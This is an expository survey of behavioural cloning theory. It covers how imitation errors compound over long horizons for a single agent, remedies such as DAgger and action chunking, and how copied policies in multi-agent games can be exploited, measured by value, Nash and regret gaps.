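# Behavioural cloning in multi-agent games: how imitation errors compound and when copied policies can be exploited

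## Games, policies and learning by copying

Behavioural cloning trains a machine to act by copying recorded actions. A designer collects examples of an expert at work, each pairing a situation with the expert's action, and fits a model that predicts the action from the situation. The model then acts in the expert's place. The designer does not need to define a reward, which for many tasks is harder than giving a demonstration, and the fitting is ordinary supervised learning, which is also used to train image classifiers. Behavioural cloning is a form of imitation learning, whose applications include robotics, autonomous driving and text generation (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*).

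Most of the theory deals with a single agent. Games are harder because the other players have their own interests and may change what they do once they learn how the copy behaves. Both cases use mostly the same terms.

### States, actions and policies

A Markov decision process describes one agent making a sequence of choices. At each step the agent is in a state s, picks an action a, collects a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. An episode either lasts a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon, or has no fixed end. If it has no fixed end, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon and equals 100 steps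 when γ = 0.99.

A Markov game extends a Markov decision process to n players, who all act simultaneously. Their choices form a joint action, which determines both the next state and the rewards, and each player i has a separate reward function rᵢ. A Markov decision process is the case n = 1, as Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) point out in *Matching Multiple Experts*. If every player but one sticks to a fixed way of playing, the remaining player also faces a Markov decision process, because the others' behaviour becomes part of the transition probabilities. This fact matters for almost every proof in the field.

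Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) built a three-state game in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*. Two players start in s₁. Both choose an action, but only player 2's choice has any effect. Action b₁ leads to s₂ and b₂ leads to s₃. In the new state both choose once more, and the episode ends. The game is zero-sum, so whatever player 1 wins, player 2 loses. Neither player wins or loses anything in s₁ or s₂. With payoffs simplified from the original, player 1 wins 0.2 in s₃ by playing a₁ and loses 1 by playing a₂, whatever player 2 does.

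A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. In games with a fixed horizon, the policy may also change from step to step. If players randomise independently, their joint policy is a product policy, in which the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. Some coordinated behaviour does not have this form. For example, two drivers who obey a traffic light at a crossing may each go half the time but never both at once, which independent choices cannot produce. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies such joint policies, in which a mediator sends each agent a private recommendation. Most of the other work on games assumes product policies.

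Suppose that in the three-state game, expert player 2 always plays b₁. Expert player 1 plays a₁ in s₁ and would play a₁ in s₃. In s₂, where the choice makes no difference, player 1 plays a₁ 60% of the time. Play therefore always goes from s₁ to s₂.

An occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state. In the discounted case it is

μ(s) = (1−γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(the state at step t is s),

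and with a fixed horizon it is the plain average over the H steps. For the expert pair above the occupancy is ½ on s₁, ½ on s₂ and 0 on s₃. Multiplying by the action probabilities gives the state-action occupancy ρ(s, a) = μ(s) π(a | s). Expected total reward is nothing more than the reward of each state-action pair weighted by ρ and scaled up by the horizon, so two joint policies with the same ρ earn every player the same amount. Bergerault and colleagues prove that two such policies must also visit the same states and choose actions with the same probabilities in all of them. About the states that neither visits, equal occupancy implies nothing. A state like s₃, which the expert's own play never reaches but which a player can reach by deviating, is an off-path state.

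### Copying as maximum likelihood

Behavioural cloning picks the policy under which the recorded actions were most probable. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, set out the derivation for a single agent. The probability of one recorded trajectory is the probability of its first state, times the probability of each action given its state, times the probability of each transition. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

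log P(trajectory) = Σₕ log π(aₕ | sₕ) + terms that do not involve π.

The transition terms come from the environment and are the same for every policy the learner tries, so they drop out of the comparison. This leaves a prediction problem, which the learner can solve without rewards or a model of the environment. Engineers usually state the same objective with the sign reversed, as minimising the negative log-likelihood, or "log loss". The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes the cloning of probabilistic policies for robots this way.

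In a Markov game, each step contributes one such term per player. The sum splits into one sum per player, so the learner can fit each player's policy separately. The result is therefore a product policy.

When the states are few enough to list in a table, the maximisation has an exact answer. Let N(s) be the number of times state s occurs in the data and N(s, a) the number of times the player took action a there. The part of the log-likelihood that concerns s is Σₐ N(s, a) log π(a | s), and among all probability distributions over actions the one that maximises it is

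π̂(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s).

The copy plays each action as often as the expert did in the recordings. If player 1 plays a₁ in s₂ in 62 of 100 recorded episodes of the three-state game, the copy of player 1 plays a₁ there with probability 0.62.

That formula is undefined where N(s) = 0. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, follow the usual convention and let the copy choose uniformly at random in any state that never occurred. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, observe that the probability of a trajectory does not depend on what the expert would do in states the trajectory does not visit. Every way of filling in the unseen states therefore has the same likelihood, and the uniform rule is a conventional guess that breaks the tie.

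With one agent, the loss from guessing is limited, and more data removes it. Xu and colleagues work through an example with two steps, each worth a reward of 1 if the agent does what the expert would do. The agent starts in one of two good states with equal probability, and a single wrong action sends it to a bad state for the rest of the episode. The data consist of two trajectories that both happen to start in the first good state. The copy acts perfectly in that state but guesses in the second, where it is wrong half the time. It therefore goes wrong in a quarter of all episodes and loses 2 each time, for an average loss of 0.5 out of 2. Because the expert starts in the second state half the time, a few more recordings would almost certainly include it. In the three-state game, however, the expert pair never visits s₃, so no number of recordings will include it, and the copy of player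 1 will still guess there.

Neural networks share parameters between states instead of storing a separate table entry for each one, so they produce an output even for a state missing from the recordings, based on the recorded states it resembles. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, analyse this for games in which known numerical features describe each state and action. In these games, the recordings carry information about an unseen state if its features overlap with those of seen states. The copied policy can then make an informed guess, but the guess is only reliable to the extent that similar features go with similar correct actions.

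### How far the copy is from the expert

The cloning error, written ε, measures how much the copy's action probabilities differ from the expert's. For a single state the natural measure is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences over all actions:

‖π̂(· | s) − π(· | s)‖₁ = Σₐ |π̂(a | s) − π(a | s)|.

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 2, for distributions that share no action. Bergerault and colleagues average this distance over states, weighting each by how often the expert visits it, and take the largest result among the players. In the example, the copy of player 1 matches exactly in s₁ and is off by |0.62 − 0.60| + |0.38 − 0.40| = 0.04 in s₂. Each of these two states has weight ½, so ε = 0.02. The state s₃ has weight 0, so the copy's behaviour there does not affect ε.

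Other papers use the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance and runs from 0 to 1. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. When the expert always takes the same action in a state, total variation is the chance that the copy takes a different one. Rajaraman and colleagues use it for their single-agent bounds. In both of their 2025 papers, Freihaut and colleagues write "TV" for the full sum without the half, which is the L1 distance. An L1 error of 0.02 is an error of 0.01 in standard total variation, so comparing the constants in two theorems requires checking which convention each one follows.

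### Best responses and equilibrium

A best response is a policy that gives a player the highest return when everyone else's policy stays fixed. Fixing the other policies leaves the player with a Markov decision process, so a best response always exists in the finite games considered here, though there may be several. A Nash equilibrium is a product policy in which each player's policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

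The expert pair in the three-state game passes this test. If player 1 would play a₁ in s₃, player 2 loses 0.2 by going there and nothing by staying away, so b₁ is the best response. If player 2 always plays b₁, player 1 gets 0 whatever it does, so every policy is a best response, including one that would play a₂ in s₃. Such a policy cannot be part of the equilibrium, because player 1 would lose in s₃ and player 2 would therefore go there. Player 2 stays away from s₃ because of what player 1 would do there, even though the expert pair never reaches that state.

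When the copy replaces player 1, it plays a₁ and a₂ with equal probability in s₃ and loses 0.4 on average (half of 0.2 minus half of 1). Player 2's best response changes from b₁ to b₂, for a gain of 0.4 per episode. More recordings would bring the copy's probabilities in s₂ arbitrarily close to 0.60, driving ε to zero, but player 2 would still gain 0.4.

The size of that loss depends on the payoffs. In the original version by Freihaut and colleagues, s₃ holds a slightly uneven version of Matching Pennies, in which player 1 wins if the two choices match and player 2 wins if they differ. The payoffs are 1 and −1, except that one of the two matches gives player 1 an extra Δ. Equilibrium play there is close to an even coin flip and is worth Δ/(4+Δ) to player 1. The uniform guess guarantees player 1 at least 0, which is almost as good when Δ is small. The same guess can therefore be nearly harmless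 in one game and cause a large loss in another that produces identical recordings. A learner without the rewards cannot tell which game it is in.

In single-agent theory, Foster and colleagues let the expert be any policy, optimal or not, and ask only that the copy earn about as much. That target is unclear when there are several reward functions, because what a policy earns depends on what the others do. In a zero-sum game, any change that helps one player hurts the other, so no joint policy is best for everybody. Freihaut and colleagues therefore require the expert to be an equilibrium, in which no agent benefits from deviating. This also helps with measurement. No agent can profit by deviating from an exact equilibrium, so if one can profit by deviating from the copy, copying must have introduced that opportunity. The assumption is strong for demonstrations by people, since human drivers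 or card players need not be anywhere near an equilibrium.

Tang and colleagues use a broader notion, the correlated equilibrium, which suits a game with a mediator. In a correlated equilibrium, no agent can gain by disobeying the mediator's recommendations if the others obey. This allows agents to coordinate as drivers do at a traffic light, which product policies exclude.

### Recordings, or an expert who answers questions

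So far the learner has had only a fixed dataset of the expert's recorded play. With a queryable expert, the learner instead plays the game itself, using policies it chooses, and can ask what the expert would do in any state it reaches. Rajaraman and colleagues distinguish an intermediate case, in which the learner has only recordings but knows the transition probabilities, as it would with an accurate simulator.

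Viano and colleagues call the queryable expert a much more powerful form of access, because the learner can ask about states the expert never visits. In the three-state game, the learner can play b₂ on player 2's behalf, arrive in s₃, and ask the expert what to do. The expert answers a₁, which the learner could not have learned from a million recordings. A simulator would not have helped, because it would show that b₂ leads to s₃ but not what the expert does there.

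Such access is often unavailable, as when the learner has a log of past matches but no access to the players who produced it. Foster and colleagues note that access can be costly or infeasible, and that learning from fixed data is still the dominant practice.

A cloned policy can leave the recorded states in two ways. The first is through its own mistakes. For example, a robot misjudges a grasp, sees something that no demonstration contained, and does worse from there on. For this reason, *Physical AI* warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is running. Such compounding errors are the classic problem of single-agent theory. The second way is through another player's choices, which can lead to new states even if the copy makes no mistake. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with an app that recommends routes to drivers. If all the drivers obey, the new version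 of the app only has to leave them as well off as the old one did, which means that the value gap is small. If some drivers take another road whenever that suits them better, the relevant measure is how much they can gain by doing so, which in a game of independent players is the Nash gap. The cloning error is an average over the states that the expert's own play visits. What does a small cloning error guarantee once the other players can react?

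## How small imitation errors accumulate when one agent acts alone

With no other players to react, a small cloning error guarantees a small loss, though how small depends on the length of the episode. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved an upper bound on this loss that grows with the square of the episode length. Later work has found conditions under which the loss grows more slowly, and others, mostly in robotics, under which it grows exponentially.

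Here, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so the total reward over an episode of H steps is at most H. The cloning error ε is measured in standard total variation distance. If the expert never randomises, ε is the copy's chance of choosing a wrong action per step.

### Where the square comes from

The proof replaces the expert by the copy one step at a time. Let J(t) be the expected total reward when the expert plays the first t steps and the copy plays the rest. Then J(H) is the expert's value, J(0) is the copy's, and the value gap is the sum of the differences J(t) − J(t−1) for t = 1 to H. In both J(t) and J(t−1) the expert plays the first t−1 steps, so the state at step t has the same distribution, and in both the copy plays from step t+1 onwards. Only the choice at step t differs. Write Q̂ₜ(s, a) for the reward the copy collects from step t onwards if it takes action a in state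 s. The sum becomes

J(expert) − J(copy) = Σₜ E[ Q̂ₜ(s, expert's action) − Q̂ₜ(s, copy's action) ],

where s follows the distribution of states the expert reaches at step t. This identity is the performance difference lemma, usually credited to Sham Kakade.

Suppose the two action distributions in s are a total variation distance εₜ(s) apart. Their random draws can then be paired so that both give the same action except with probability εₜ(s). If the actions agree, the term is zero. If they differ, at most the remaining H−t+1 steps of reward are at stake, which is no more than H. Adding up the steps gives

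J(expert) − J(copy) ≤ H · (ε₁ + … + ε_H) = H · Hε = εH²,

where εₜ is the average of εₜ(s) over those states. One factor of H comes from drift. The copy has H opportunities to leave the expert's path, so the chance that it has left by the end of the episode is at most Hε. The other factor is the value lost at the wrong action, on the pessimistic assumption that the copy earns nothing afterwards. Ross and Bagnell proved the bound for deterministic experts. Rajaraman and colleagues extended it to experts who randomise, and added the obvious cap: the loss cannot exceed H, so it is at most the smaller of H and εH².

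Rajaraman and colleagues also give an informal example that comes within a factor of about two of the bound. The copy errs with probability ε at each step until its first mistake, and after that it is lost and earns nothing. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and costs H−t+1. The expected loss is therefore

Σₜ ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹ (H−t+1).

The table shows this for ε = 0.001 and compares it with a task in which the copy loses one step per mistake and then continues as normal.

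| Steps H | Bound εH² | Lost after the first mistake | Each mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 40 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 | 1.0 |

Doubling the episode length from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss in one task and doubles it in the other. The copy is equally accurate on the expert's data in both, so cloning error alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of task.

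Discounted problems behave the same way, with the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) in place of H. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) measures the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which fitting by log loss reduces. If that error is ε, the value gap is at most a constant times √ε/(1−γ)². The square root comes from converting the divergence into total variation, and a three-state example shows that the square on the effective horizon cannot be removed in general. The paper also compares cloning with generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until a classifier can no longer distinguish its state-action pairs from the expert's. The adversarial method's bound contains only one factor of 1/(1−γ), because an error measured on the occupancy already includes the drift. However, the learner must run its own policy in the environment during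 training.

### Mistakes the expert could undo

The replacement can also run in the opposite order, with the copy playing first and the expert taking over. The same telescoping sum then gives

J(expert) − J(copy) = Σₜ E[ Q*ₜ(s, expert's action) − Q*ₜ(s, copy's action) ],

where Q*ₜ is the value of an action followed by expert play, and s now follows the states that the copy reaches. Each term is the cost of a wrong action to an agent who plays like the expert from the next step on. The largest such cost is the recoverability constant, u. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, used this form to prove that the value gap is at most uHε′, where ε′ is the copy's error rate in the states it reaches itself.

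If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and H² becomes uH. If a single mistake can ruin the episode, u is as large as H and the factor stays at H². A small u does not by itself give behavioural cloning the uH factor, because cloning makes ε small, not ε′.

A car on a 100-step road illustrates the difference. Each wrong action adds 1 to the loss, and the first one puts the car on the hard shoulder. An expert would steer straight back with no further loss, so u = 1. The copy was trained without recordings from the hard shoulder, and in the worst case it acts wrongly there for the rest of the episode. With ε = 0.001, its expected loss is again 4.9, because ε′ has risen to 0.049. If a cliff replaces the hard shoulder, the expected loss is still 4.9, but now because u = 100. Expert advice on what to do after a slip would help the copy on the hard shoulder,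 but not after it has gone over the cliff.

DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the algorithm Ross and colleagues proposed, collects exactly this advice. It works in rounds:

1. The expert acts, and the learner fits a first copy to the recordings.
2. The current copy acts, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
3. The learner adds these pairs to all the earlier data, fits a new copy to the whole pool, and returns to step 2.

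In early rounds the expert may take some of the actions, because a poor first copy acting alone would spend its time in states that a better copy will never reach. After the last round, the designer keeps the copy that does best on validation data.

The proof treats each round as one turn of an online prediction game, in which the learner commits to a policy and then finds out the policy's error on the states it led to. Fitting the whole pool means choosing the policy that would have done best so far. For suitable loss functions, the average error of this strategy approaches ε_N, the average error of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one of the copies must therefore have an error close to ε_N on its own states. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, its value gap is at most uHε_N plus a constant. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, Super Mario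 Bros. and handwriting recognition, and it outperformed earlier methods on the two games.

The guarantee is weak when ε_N is large. This can happen because the pool contains awkward states that the expert would never have entered, and a policy class that fits the expert well on its usual path may fit it badly there. DAgger has another problem in games, because an opponent can force the learner into states that its own play would not reach. The section on asking the expert covers this.

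### How much data it takes

A designer does not choose ε directly, but can choose how many recordings to collect. Rajaraman and colleagues worked out what loss to expect from N recordings when the expert is deterministic, the set of |S| states is finite, and the policy may differ at every step.

In this setting the copy errs only in states missing from its recordings. Suppose the expert visits a state at a given step with probability p. That state is missing from all N recordings with probability (1−p)ᴺ, so it contributes p(1−p)ᴺ to the expected error. This contribution is at most 1/(eN) for any p, where e ≈ 2.718, because common states are almost sure to be in the data and rare ones add little to the error. Summing over states gives an ε of at most |S|/(eN), and multiplying by H² gives a value gap of order |S|H²/N. With 100 states, guaranteeing the ε = 0.001 used in the examples above takes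 about 37,000 recordings.

They then proved that no method can improve on this order in the worst case. Their construction uses rarely visited states in which the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where the actions lead, and a wrong guess there ruins the rest of the episode. The result is stronger than the older finding that a policy with error ε can lose as much as εH², because cloning makes no mistakes on Ross and Bagnell's example for that finding after a single recording. The new lower bound also applies to a learner who can question the expert while playing N episodes, so DAgger has no advantage over cloning in the worst case. This is consistent with the uH bound, because u is of order H in the worst case.

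Knowing the transition probabilities can reduce the loss to order |S|H^{3/2}/N. Rajaraman and colleagues split the recordings in half and copied the expert exactly in every state found in the first half. For the remaining states, they used the known transitions to search for actions that would reproduce the visits seen in the second half.

For an expert who randomises, the εH² bound can overstate the loss. Observed action frequencies differ from the true probabilities by an error of order √(|A|/N) for |A| actions, so the bound falls slowly as N grows. But these errors are random, and a frequency is as likely to be too high as too low. By pairing the copy's random choices with the expert's, Rajaraman and colleagues showed that, on average over datasets, only visits to unrecorded states contribute to the loss. This again gives a bound of |S|H²/N, up to a factor of log N.

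In 2024, Foster and colleagues challenged the long-standing usual reading of these results, that cloning suits short tasks and interactive methods suit long ones. A policy with a separate table for every step learns nothing about step 11 from what the expert did at step 10. But most policies in practice use a single network for all steps (parameter sharing), so one recording of H steps supplies H examples of the same rule.

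Their analysis replaces the average error per step with the probability ρ that the copy and the expert disagree at least once in a whole episode. Up to the first disagreement the two produce the same trajectory. It therefore makes no difference whether ρ is measured on the expert's episodes or the copy's, and the mismatch between the two sets of states, which caused the drift problem, disappears from the calculation. An episode without disagreement loses nothing, and one with disagreement loses at most R, the largest total reward an episode can yield. The value gap is therefore at most Rρ. Log loss fits the probability of whole trajectories, which controls ρ directly. For a deterministic expert and n recordings, the value gap is, with probability 1−δ, at most

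8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among. H does not appear. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 recordings, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.14, whether an episode lasts a hundred steps or ten thousand.

The older εH² inequality remains true. What changes is the amount of data needed to make the error small, and the improvement depends on several conditions:

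- The policy class must contain the expert, or at least come close.
- Its size must not grow with the horizon. With separate parameters for each step, log |Π| is proportional to H, which puts one factor of H back.
- The total reward must stay bounded as episodes get longer, as when a task pays 1 for success and 0 for failure. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = H and the loss is linear in H with parameter sharing and quadratic without it.
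- The expert must be deterministic for the fast 1/n rate. For a randomising expert with rewards at every step, the number of recordings needed for a given accuracy can still grow as H².

Foster and colleagues proved that, under parameter sharing and without further assumptions, even a learner with access to the expert cannot improve on the linear rate for dense rewards. They also trained policies to imitate a simulated walking robot and an Atari player on episodes of varying length. With total reward normalised, the loss stayed level for the robot as the horizon grew and fell slightly for the Atari player.

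Practitioners nevertheless kept finding that interactive methods did better. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is because the recorded expert is often a noisy version of the one the designer wants. In their model, the expert follows its intended policy with probability 1−η at each of H steps and otherwise acts from a noise distribution. To match the intended policy from recordings alone, the learner needs a number of trajectories that grows like (1−η)⁻ᴴ, even if it knows η and the noise distribution. With 5% noise and 100 steps, only about one recording in 170 is free of noise, so the data contain few examples of the late stages of noise-free play. If the learner can query the same noisy expert in states it chooses, the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially in H.

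They tested this on long sums in modular arithmetic and on school mathematics problems, with language models as both teacher and student. Their interactive method did about as well as cloning when the teacher was noise-free and far better when it was noisy. Foster and colleagues' guarantee still holds with a noisy teacher, but it only ensures that the student matches that teacher, which is the wrong target.

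### Continuous actions

All the bounds so far measure error by how often the copy's action differs from the expert's. That measure is useless for a steering angle or a motor torque, because two real numbers almost never agree exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner can estimate a smooth function to within about 1/n from n samples, yet its predictions are exactly right with probability zero. The cloning error of such a copy in total variation is 1, the maximum, however close its actions are to the expert's.

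A natural alternative is to measure the distance between the learner's action and the expert's. The performance difference lemma still bounds the loss, now by that distance times the sensitivity of future reward to a small change in action. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that this sensitivity can grow exponentially with the horizon H, even in systems where the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially both when nobody intervenes and when the expert is in control. Their result covers any learner whose policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and has any added noise independent of the state. For each such learner, there is a problem in their family on which the loss is at least of order 1.05ᴴ times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

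The proof centres on a pair of two-dimensional systems. The expert's demonstrations near the origin stay on one axis, where the two systems and their experts look identical. Small errors elsewhere push the copy off this axis, and it responds with an action equal to a times the deviation, where a is a number the data do not determine. At each step the first system multiplies the deviation by 1 + μ + a, and the second multiplies it by a − 1 + μ/4, where μ is a small positive constant. The copy is safe in both systems only if both multipliers lie between −1 and 1. But they differ by 2 + ¾μ, whatever a is, so at least one lies outside that range and the deviation grows in that system. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would contradict the demonstrations.

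In simulations of a system built this way, the copy's error on held-out expert data fell during training, but its performance when in control got worse. Pure random noise did better than any of the learned policies. The result is worse if the system is unstable without control, because the factor can then be 2ᴴ for any method that learns from expert recordings alone. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that plain cloning avoids the exponential growth if the recorded states are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert's control is stabilising.

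In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) turned these observations into two practical remedies. One is action chunking, in which the copy predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several before looking at the state again. The copy cannot react to its own errors during a chunk, so it cannot amplify them, and the system's natural stability damps them. If the system is stable without control and the chunks are long enough, the error over the whole trajectory is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, regardless of the horizon. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system.

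The other remedy is to add random noise to the expert's actions as they are carried out, but record the actions the expert intended. The recordings then show how the expert corrects small deviations. Zhang and colleagues mix these runs with clean ones, because a copy trained only on noisy runs would learn about the states near the expert's path but too little about the path itself. With smooth dynamics and a stabilising expert, the trajectory error grows at most linearly with the horizon, even where the uncontrolled system is unstable. On simulated running robots, adding noise in this way did about as well as DAgger, without consulting the expert again. Chunking performed very badly on one of the same robots, a two-legged runner that is unstable without feedback, although it greatly improved success on a simulated tool-hanging task.

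*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) complicates the explanation for chunking. It considers systems in which a small change in state or action changes the next state by no more than the same amount. Suppose the copy's state is off by d, and its action in any given state is off by up to ε. Its action is then off by up to d + ε and the next state by up to 2d + ε, so the deviation can roughly double at every step and grow on the order of 2ᴴ. If the copy instead plays k actions chosen from one observation, the deviation after those k steps is at most (k+1)d + kε, and the overall growth falls to (k+1)^{H/k}. Lazzati and colleagues proved that the same bound holds for a policy that picks one action at every step using the observation from k steps ago. On this account, the benefit comes from using older observations,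 which contain less accumulated error, rather than from making fewer decisions.

Their experiments only partly support this. The figures are percentage success rates on two simulated benchmarks, for the best chunk length and the best delay.

| Policy | Libero-90 (90 household tasks) | Robomimic tool-hanging |
|---|---|---|
| One action from the current observation | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Chunks of actions | 89.2 | 75.2 |
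| One action from a delayed observation | 94.0 | 51.6 |

Delay does better than chunking on the household tasks and much worse on tool-hanging. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to an averaging effect, in which a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different delays. Choosing the delay at random during execution raised the tool-hanging score to 71.8%. Human habits also matter. People opening a drawer tend to pause after gripping the handle, and a policy that sees only the current state cannot tell how long the pause has lasted.

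*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) likewise finds that compounding errors are only part of the reason for chunking. When the expert's actions depended only on the current state, longer chunks helped at the smallest data size, 100 demonstrations, where executing four actions at a time worked best. Measures that reduce compounding errors changed the best chunk length only modestly, and whether the expert's actions depended on the past mattered more. The exponential lower bounds therefore describe worst cases, and errors in a typical robot task may be far smaller.

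Another common practice is to divide continuous actions into a finite set of bins, which makes exact agreement possible again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that with a smooth scheme, such as regular binning, the rounding error when the policy runs stays comparable to the rounding error on the expert's data. Some learned schemes fit the expert's data closely but still do much worse when the policy runs.

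If the horizon is fixed, the value gap shrinks to zero as the cloning error does, even in settings where the gap can grow exponentially with the horizon. When ε is measured in total variation, this follows from the εH² bound in every Markov decision process with bounded rewards. In the 200-step example, cutting ε from 0.001 to 0.0001 cuts the loss from 18.8 to 2.0. When errors are measured as distances, the guarantee requires smooth dynamics, policies and rewards, and the constant in the bound may be as large as 2ᴴ, but it does not change as the error shrinks. The guarantee holds because a lone agent's surroundings respond to its actions in a fixed way. Until the copy makes a mistake, it stays in states the expert might have reached, and its chance of making one is at most Hε. In a game, another player can move the copy out of those states even if it has made no mistake.

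## Loss among copies and loss to an opponent who adapts

When copied policies fill every seat in a game, any loss comes from their own mistakes. The value gap measures this loss, and the single-agent theory applies with small changes. When a player who studies the copies and responds as well as possible takes one seat, the outcome depends on how the copies behave in any situation that player can bring about. The Nash gap and the regret gap measure how much such a player could gain.

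In this section, the reward at each step lies between −1 and 1, and cloning errors are L1 distances. The experts' joint policy is π, the copies' joint policy is π̂, and Vᵢ(π) is player i's expected total reward when everyone follows π.

### Three gaps

The value gap is the largest loss any player suffers when copies replace all the experts:

value gap = maxᵢ [ Vᵢ(π) − Vᵢ(π̂) ].

It is negative if the copies happen to serve every player better than the experts did.

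The Nash gap, or exploitability, compares the copies with the best response to them. Writing π̂₋ᵢ for the copies of everyone except player i,

Nash gap = maxᵢ [ max over π′ᵢ of Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π̂₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π̂) ].

The most any player can gain by changing only its own policy is never negative, because a player can always keep its current policy. This gain is zero exactly when the copies form a Nash equilibrium.

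The regret gap measures how much more exploitable the copies are than the experts. The regret R(π) is the most that any one player can gain by changing its own behaviour while the others follow π. If π is the experts' joint policy and π̂ is the copies', the regret gap is R(π̂) − R(π). When the experts are at an equilibrium, R(π) is zero and the regret gap is R(π̂), which is the Nash gap if the copies randomise independently. With other experts, the two measures can differ widely. If human card players are exploitable for 0.5 per hand and so are their copies, the regret gap is 0 because copying did not make the players more exploitable, but the Nash gap is 0.5 because the copies are still easy to beat.

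For a single agent, the regret gap equals the value gap. Tang and colleagues point out that a lone agent's deviation is another policy, so the best deviation earns the optimal value V\*. The regret gap is then (V\* − V(π̂)) − (V\* − V(π)) = V(π) − V(π̂).

Papers differ in how they combine the players. Tang and colleagues, Bergerault and colleagues and Viano and colleagues take the maximum, as above. In both of their 2025 papers, Freihaut and colleagues use a different formula for two-player zero-sum games. With V for player 1's total reward, μ̂ for the copy of player 1 and ν̂ for the copy of player 2, it is

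max over μ of V(μ, ν̂) − min over ν of V(μ̂, ν).

Adding and subtracting V(μ̂, ν̂) shows that this is the sum of the two players' gains from deviating. With n players, the sum is between one and n times the largest single gain. The same pair of policies can therefore have a Nash gap of 0.1 in a paper that uses the largest gain and 0.2 in one that uses the sum.

### Where the measures come from

The regret comparison goes back to *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011). They studied one-shot games, in which each player acts once, from the position of an observer who sees the players' actions but not their payoffs. The observer knows that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, but doesn't know the weights. A player's regret is how much it could gain by following a rule such as "whenever the plan is to go left, go right instead". Waugh and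 colleagues required the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the observed behaviour under every possible weighting. If a prediction breaks this condition, then under some possible payoffs the players would prefer what they actually did to what was predicted.

The condition does not assume that the observed players were fully rational, because it uses their own regret as the standard. The observer also does not have to guess the payoffs. Waugh and colleagues proved that the condition is equivalent to linear constraints requiring the effect of each deviation from the predicted behaviour to be a weighted average of the effects of deviations from the observed behaviour. Many predictions usually satisfy these constraints, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one.

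In a one-shot game, the frequencies of the joint actions determine every player's regret under any given payoffs, so with enough observations we can estimate that regret accurately. In 2024, Tang and colleagues extended the comparison to Markov games, where observed play is no longer enough to determine regret. A deviation can depend on the state as well as the recommended action, and it can lead to off-path states, where regret depends on recommendations that the recordings do not contain.

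*On Imitation in Mean-Field Games* (Ramponi, He and colleagues, 2023) defines a similar measure, the Nash imitation gap. A mean-field game models a population so large that no individual affects it noticeably. The gap is the most that an individual can gain by deviating when the whole population uses the copied policy. Earlier work had studied how well one copy does in a population that stays at the expert equilibrium, but if everyone adopts the copied policy, as drivers might adopt the same navigation app, the population changes too. If the players do not affect one another and the expert is optimal, the gap equals the ordinary single-agent value gap. Bergerault and colleagues adopted the definition for games with a finite number of players, where it is the Nash gap above.

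### Copies playing copies

If each of n players has a copy with cloning error at most ε, the copies together behave like a single agent with error at most nε. To see why, treat the joint action as one agent's action and compare the two joint distributions in some state. With two players, replacing one policy at a time gives

Σ |π̂₁π̂₂ − π₁π₂| ≤ Σ |π̂₁ − π₁| π̂₂ + Σ π₁ |π̂₂ − π₂| = ‖π̂₁ − π₁‖₁ + ‖π̂₂ − π₂‖₁,

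where the sums run over all pairs of actions. With n players there are n such terms. Averaged over the states the experts visit, each is at most ε, so the joint error is at most nε.

The performance difference lemma from the previous section now applies to each player's reward, with the joint action in place of the single agent's action. As before, it multiplies the error by two factors of the effective horizon, so

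value gap ≤ nε/(1−γ)²,

which is the bound that Bergerault and colleagues give. With two players, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, it comes to 20, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 200.

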